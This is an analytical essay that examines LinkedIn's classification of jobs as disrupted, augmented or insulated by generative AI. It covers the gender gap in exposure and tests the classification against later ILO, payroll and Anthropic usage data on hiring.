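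The March 2025 paper has newer figures but doesn't name the countries they cover. Among women without AI engineering skills, 38.4% were in disrupted roles and just over 28% in augmented ones. Only 1.1% of women on LinkedIn listed such skills, so this group includes nearly all women on the site. The augmented share is far above the 6% in the November 2023 report, which is another reason to think the November figures are outliers.

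Members with AI engineering skills were much more likely to be in augmented roles (57.2% of women and 65.4% of men). The World Economic Forum suggests that women in disrupted roles who have these skills should find it relatively easy to move to augmented ones. This may be true, but the figures don't show it. Engineers and data scientists list machine learning because their jobs require it, and an office manager who learned it wouldn't automatically get one of those jobs.

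### Different jobs, even in the same industry

LinkedIn attributes the gender gap partly to occupational segregation, the tendency of women and men to work in different occupations. In the US data, women hold 91% of medical administrative assistant jobs, 88% of office manager jobs and 87% of legal assistant jobs, which LinkedIn considers open to disruption. Men hold 94% of electrical engineering jobs, 89% of mechanical engineering jobs and 88% of computer network technician jobs, which it considers open to augmentation. But occupations are the only possible source of the gap, as they are of the differences between generations, because LinkedIn classifies jobs and not individual members.

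Mandala reports that soft skills make up 13.6% of the skills women list worldwide, compared with 10.5% for men. Many soft skills are on LinkedIn's list of skills that complement generative AI, so if LinkedIn classified individual members, some women would probably move from disrupted to augmented.

Occupational segregation also lowers many women's exposure. Nursing and childcare employ mostly women, and LinkedIn rates both as having few replicable skills. In Australia, health care and social assistance has the highest share of women of any industry (77%) and the lowest exposure (27%). Mandala writes that the industries most affected by GAI typically have more women workers, but its own figures don't support this. Assuming women and men in the same industry are equally exposed, those figures imply that 49% of employed women and 52% of employed men are in exposed jobs.

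So the higher exposure of women on LinkedIn must come from the jobs they hold within industries, or from differences in which women join the site. A hospital's office manager has more use for a LinkedIn profile than a care assistant does. If this is true across the health sector, LinkedIn's data will exaggerate women's exposure.

Even so, the gap appears to run in the same direction in many countries. LinkedIn's *Generative AI and Gender* (2024), a research note by Carpanelli and her colleagues Matthew Baird and Silvia Lara, found that women were more likely to hold jobs open to disruption, and men to hold jobs that GAI could augment. LinkedIn research cited by the World Economic Forum found a higher share of men in augmented roles in 95% of 74 countries. That count is more reliable than a ranking of countries by exposure would be, since it only compares women and men within each country.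 But it counts small and large gaps equally, and it could be wrong where women and men join LinkedIn for different kinds of work.

### What the OECD and the International Labour Organization found

The OECD found that women and men face roughly the same exposure to AI overall. This result is an unweighted average of 22 countries, mostly European, so Estonia counts as much as the United States. It also covers AI in general, not just generative AI.

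The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found a much larger relative difference between women and men when it looked at the jobs most exposed to GAI. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs were in its highest-risk category in 2025, compared with 3.5% of men's, according to the United Nations University's *The AI Gender Trap*. LinkedIn's global disrupted shares were 49% for women and 45% for men.

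These results are compatible because the ILO's category is much narrower. Among 100 women and 100 men, 55 women and 54 men might have exposed jobs, while ten of the women and four of the men have the most exposed jobs. Clerical work would produce this pattern. Women do most of it, and Elizabeth Greenberg reports in *Women More Affected by GenAI Than Male Workers, UN Report Finds* that the ILO rated it the most exposed of all. LinkedIn's median split can't identify such a group, since it counts an occupation just above the median the same as one at the very top.

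In 2026 the ILO found women more exposed to GAI than men in 88% of the countries it analysed, according to the trade initiative eTrade for all. Over 40% of women's employment was exposed in some economies, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines. Like LinkedIn, the ILO attributes the difference to women being concentrated in jobs such as secretary, receptionist and payroll clerk, while more men work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades. The ILO's figures are a useful check on LinkedIn's because they cover employment as a whole, not just LinkedIn members.

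The ILO's 2025 study, however, estimated a lower level of exposure, with a quarter of the world's jobs in occupations that GAI could affect, compared with LinkedIn's 55%. Part of the difference must come from LinkedIn's median split, and part probably comes from who joins LinkedIn. Farmers and street traders make up much of the workforce in poorer countries, and few of them have much reason to join.

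### From reskilling to obsolescence

In August 2023, Kimbrough and Carpanelli used "disrupted" in a fairly mild sense, writing that these jobs "will undergo reskilling, possibly leading to more innovation". In summarizing the November results, Altman compared the disruption to a startup shaking up an old business model and said it wasn't necessarily negative.

In March 2025 the World Economic Forum reproduced the three definitions in a table it described as adapted from Kimbrough and Carpanelli, but changed their meaning. It wrote that the skills in disrupted jobs "are likely to become obsolete" as GAI spreads. It also made the definition of augmentation more favorable by adding the word "positively" to the statement that GAI affects a large portion of the skills in these jobs. LinkedIn shares responsibility for these changes because it developed the paper jointly with the World Economic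 Forum, and Baird co-signed the preface.

The method doesn't support the stronger definition. A skill doesn't become useless to people just because GAI can perform it. Translators who check machine translations, for example, still need to know both languages. To show that a skill was becoming obsolete, LinkedIn would have needed evidence that employers had stopped asking or paying for it.

The change matters most for the gender figures, because the 2025 publications combine the new definition with what appear to be the 2023 numbers. LinkedIn had found that a third of its female US members worked in occupations with an above-median share of replicable skills and a below-median share of complementary ones. Someone who reads that figure alongside the new definition could easily conclude that a third of American women have skills that will soon be worthless. Janine Berg, a co-author of the ILO's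 2026 report, was more careful, and is quoted in Devdiscourse's *ILO Warns Generative AI Could Impact Women’s Jobs* as saying that the effect on women's jobs "is not predetermined".

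## How the classification compares with hiring and AI capability since 2023

Kimbrough and Carpanelli made few predictions that hiring data could contradict. They thought people would divide their time differently between tasks before occupations and job titles changed, and that the core skills of insulated jobs would stay much the same in the near term. They expected no occupation to disappear soon. They did not forecast total employment, writing that it was too early to know the net effect. They gave the example of the cash machine, which people in the late 1960s feared would replace bank tellers. They wrote that the number of tellers in the United States had since more than doubled, while the job had moved from clerking towards sales and customer service.

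The "disrupted" label is consistent with employers hiring either fewer translators or more, so the classification is hard to test, though not impossible.

### What would count as a test

The most direct test of the classification would be to compare each occupation's skills genome in 2023 with its genome today. If the classification works, the skills of augmented and disrupted occupations should have changed more than those of insulated ones. LinkedIn has the data for this, but its *Labor Market Report* (January 2026) doesn't include the comparison. The report does list the five fastest-growing skills in the United States, which are AI literacy, conflict mitigation, adaptability, process optimization and innovative thinking. This fits the 2023 expectation that demand for human skills would grow, but a national list can't show whether exposed occupations changed more than insulated ones.

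Hiring data could test LinkedIn's distinction between augmented and disrupted occupations. Suppose two occupations have the same share of replicable skills, but only one has many complementary skills. If those skills protect people, hiring should hold up better in that occupation. If hiring is the same in both, the list of complementary skills adds nothing to LinkedIn's measure of exposure.

Most research since 2023 has compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which shows whether exposure has so far been associated with fewer jobs. LinkedIn never predicted such a link, but many readers of its figures want to know whether there is one.

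### LinkedIn's case against blaming AI

In the January 2026 report, LinkedIn argues that AI is not the cause of slow hiring. It measures hiring by the LinkedIn Hiring Rate, the percentage of a country's members who add a new employer to their profile in the month the job begins. LinkedIn compared the three-month average for October 2025 with that for October 2019, and separately calculated how the entry-level share changed between 2022 and 2025. The table shows eight of LinkedIn's 18 job functions.

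| Job function | Change in hiring, 2019–2025 | Change in entry-level share, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical healthcare services | +20% | −0.2 points |
| Administrative | −5% | 0.0 points |
| Customer success and support | −13% | +1.1 points |
| Sales | −22% | +0.5 points |
| Marketing | −32% | −0.3 points |
| Engineering | −32% | +0.4 points |
| Media and communication | −34% | −1.5 points |
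| Product management | −36% | −1.5 points |

LinkedIn names administrative work, customer support and marketing as highly exposed to AI, and concludes that hiring in them is "not disproportionately slower". This is clearly right for administrative work and customer support. Marketing ranks near the bottom for hiring, but so do consulting and project management. The entry-level shares of new hires hardly changed, and the largest increase was in customer support, where one might have expected a fall. LinkedIn does not give the shares themselves, so it is hard to judge how large the falls in some functions are. A drop of 1.5 points is much more significant if a tenth of new hires are entry-level than if half are.

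Functions this broad can also hide large differences between occupations. If half the hiring in a function is for an exposed occupation where hiring falls by 30%, and the other half is for occupations where it rises by 20%, hiring in the whole function falls by 5%, which is the figure for administrative work. LinkedIn classified more than 600 occupations in 2023 and could publish hiring rates for its three groups, but in January it used 18 functions instead.

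The report attributes most of the change in US hiring over the previous three years to interest rates. Its main evidence is a chart of the hiring rate against the real interest rate (the Federal Reserve's policy rate minus inflation). The explanation is plausible because higher rates discourage hiring, but the chart covers only one boom and slowdown, during which companies also overhired in the pandemic and then began using AI. A chart of hiring against chatbot use since 2022 might look just as persuasive. Interest rates also affect the whole economy, so they can explain differences between occupations only if some are more sensitive to rates than others.

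Differences in hiring by company size fit the interest-rate explanation badly. LinkedIn writes in the report that small businesses are more exposed to higher interest rates than large companies, yet their hiring has slowed less. In the United States, hiring was down 21% at companies with 2 to 200 employees and 39% at those with more than 10,000. If interest rates were the main cause, one would expect a larger drop at small companies, unless large companies had much more pandemic hiring to undo.

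LinkedIn has mostly kept to this position. In April 2026 Blake Lawit, its chief legal and global affairs officer, said hiring had fallen roughly 20% since 2022 and linked the fall to interest rates, according to Roya News' *LinkedIn data reveals reasons behind global hiring slowdown* (2026). A guide for graduates that LinkedIn (2026) published the same month was less categorical. It reported that US entry-level hiring between December and February was 6% lower than a year earlier. It included AI among the causes, since new tools can speed up the research, drafting and analysis that junior employees used to do. Hiring of middle managers fell further, by 10%. *LinkedIn CEO warns the job market is 'frozen'* (Royle, 2026) reports that by November LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, was describing a "frozen job market" that was tougher for people early in their careers.

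LinkedIn also counts the jobs AI has created. Its January figure was 1.3 million worldwide, including 774,000 for data annotators, who label material for training AI. In October LinkedIn raised the figure to about 2 million without giving a period, region or method, according to Rijo (2026) in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired*. These are mostly new kinds of job, so the count can't show whether the occupations LinkedIn classified in 2023 are growing or shrinking.

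### Payroll records of young workers

The best-known evidence against LinkedIn's view comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes.

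Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The 16% headline figure in the previous version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), came instead from a model that adjusts for changes at each firm. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of young workers fell behind because firms hired fewer of them, and they were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs.

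This can be reconciled with LinkedIn's figures because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even an 11% fall among them lowers total employment by only about 1%. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI either.

LinkedIn and the payroll study conflict over entry-level work, where LinkedIn wrote in January that it did not see AI having an effect "yet". Part of the disagreement may come from the data. LinkedIn compares entry-level and experienced roles, whereas the payroll study groups workers by age, and a 24-year-old is not always in an entry-level role. LinkedIn's data also depends on members updating their profiles. A graduate who never finds a first job has no new employer to add, and may not have joined the site.

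### Interest rates, education and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation more directly than LinkedIn did. They used estimates of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates and found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for that sensitivity left the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations almost unchanged, at 17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9. The test isn't conclusive, because the estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

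The timing of the decline is harder to reconcile with AI as the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, points out that AI models could do little in 2022. It cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, partly accept this. Once they allowed for changes at each firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier falls at least partly to other causes. A start in 2024 fits AI as the cause better than one in 2022, since companies needed time to adopt it.

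Controlling for education changes the result the most. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and accounting for this halves the gap to about nine points. Young graduates may have been harmed by something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

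The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but two points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore more convincing for office industries than for the whole economy.

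There is less evidence of an AI effect in unemployment figures. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 with earlier summers, and with older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant increase, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. They did find some link with occupations that people can do remotely. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weak market for graduates. However, slower hiring doesn't necessarily raise unemployment, because people may take another kind of job, stay where they are or return to university.

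The newest figures, from November 2026, cover office workers of all ages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a calculation by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million, or about 4%, fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would imply. White-collar employment had fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people not being hired in the first place, and caution that interest rates and pandemic over-hiring may account for some of it. If this is right, the slowdown now extends well beyond the young, although "white-collar" is an even broader category than LinkedIn's functions.

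### Which tasks people actually use AI for

LinkedIn measured what AI might be able to do. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) also use Anthropic's data on what people do with its AI model, Claude. They count a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude carries out by itself get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. They then weight each task by the time workers spend on it, which isn't possible with LinkedIn's measure.

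Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but use of Claude covered only 33%, based on data from 2025. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Software engineers and customer service are also at the top of LinkedIn's 2023 table. But cooks, dishwashers and bartenders have zero coverage in Anthropic's data, whereas LinkedIn classed 54% of workers in accommodation and food services as augmented. Anthropic's data includes only its own customers, but dishwashers are unlikely to be using a different chatbot instead.

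Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers compared with workers who had no exposure. They estimate that they would have detected a difference of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. They found no such fall for older workers. This evidence is weaker than the payroll evidence but in the same direction, and it comes from a government survey meant to represent the whole country.

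Anthropic's data also allow an approximate test of augmented against disrupted occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase (a typical-sized difference between occupations) in handing tasks over. Working with Claude had no significant effect on employment growth for that age group and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

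The payroll analysis supports LinkedIn's idea that exposed jobs can fare differently depending on whether AI replaces or assists the worker. But it doesn't test LinkedIn's way of telling these jobs apart, because the researchers classified occupations by how people use AI, not by the skills the work requires. An occupation could have many complementary skills and still lose its junior jobs to automation. Testing this method would require repeating the analysis with LinkedIn's three groups.

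### How the skill lists have aged

In February 2023 LinkedIn's list of things only people could do included problem-solving, creativity and software innovation. Of these, problem-solving now least belongs on the list. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a test of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. According to Anthropic's securities filing, covered by Infobae (2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

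The 90% figure mostly confirms LinkedIn's list of replicable skills, which already included programming languages. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, much as Kimbrough and Carpanelli expected translators to do. But writing 90% of a company's code requires solving problems, so problem-solving no longer belongs on the list of things only people can do. Software innovation is less clear, because it includes deciding what to build, and the filing doesn't show how much of that people still do. "Maintenance and repair" still belongs on that list, at least where it means physical work.

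Moving a skill from the complementary list to the replicable one changes both of an occupation's shares. For example, an invented occupation with nine of its 30 core skills on each list has a 30% share of both. It counts as augmented under the medians from the earlier invented example, 22% for replicable skills and 27% for complementary ones. If three complementary skills become replicable, the shares change to 40% replicable and 20% complementary, and the occupation becomes disrupted even though nobody's job has changed. An insulated occupation can switch more easily. If six of its 30 skills are replicable and 12 are complementary, moving one skill raises its replicable share from 20% to 23%, which makes it augmented.

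These examples keep the medians fixed. If LinkedIn recalculated the medians, the effect would depend on how unevenly the skill is spread across occupations. Problem-solving, like leadership, probably ranks low in most skills genomes, so moving it might change little. Software innovation is more specialised, and moving it could change some technical occupations from augmented to disrupted.

LinkedIn does not appear to have published a revised version of either list. In its January 2026 report, LinkedIn marks five job functions as the most exposed to AI but doesn't explain how it chose them, so readers can't tell whether it still relies on the skills it listed in 2023.
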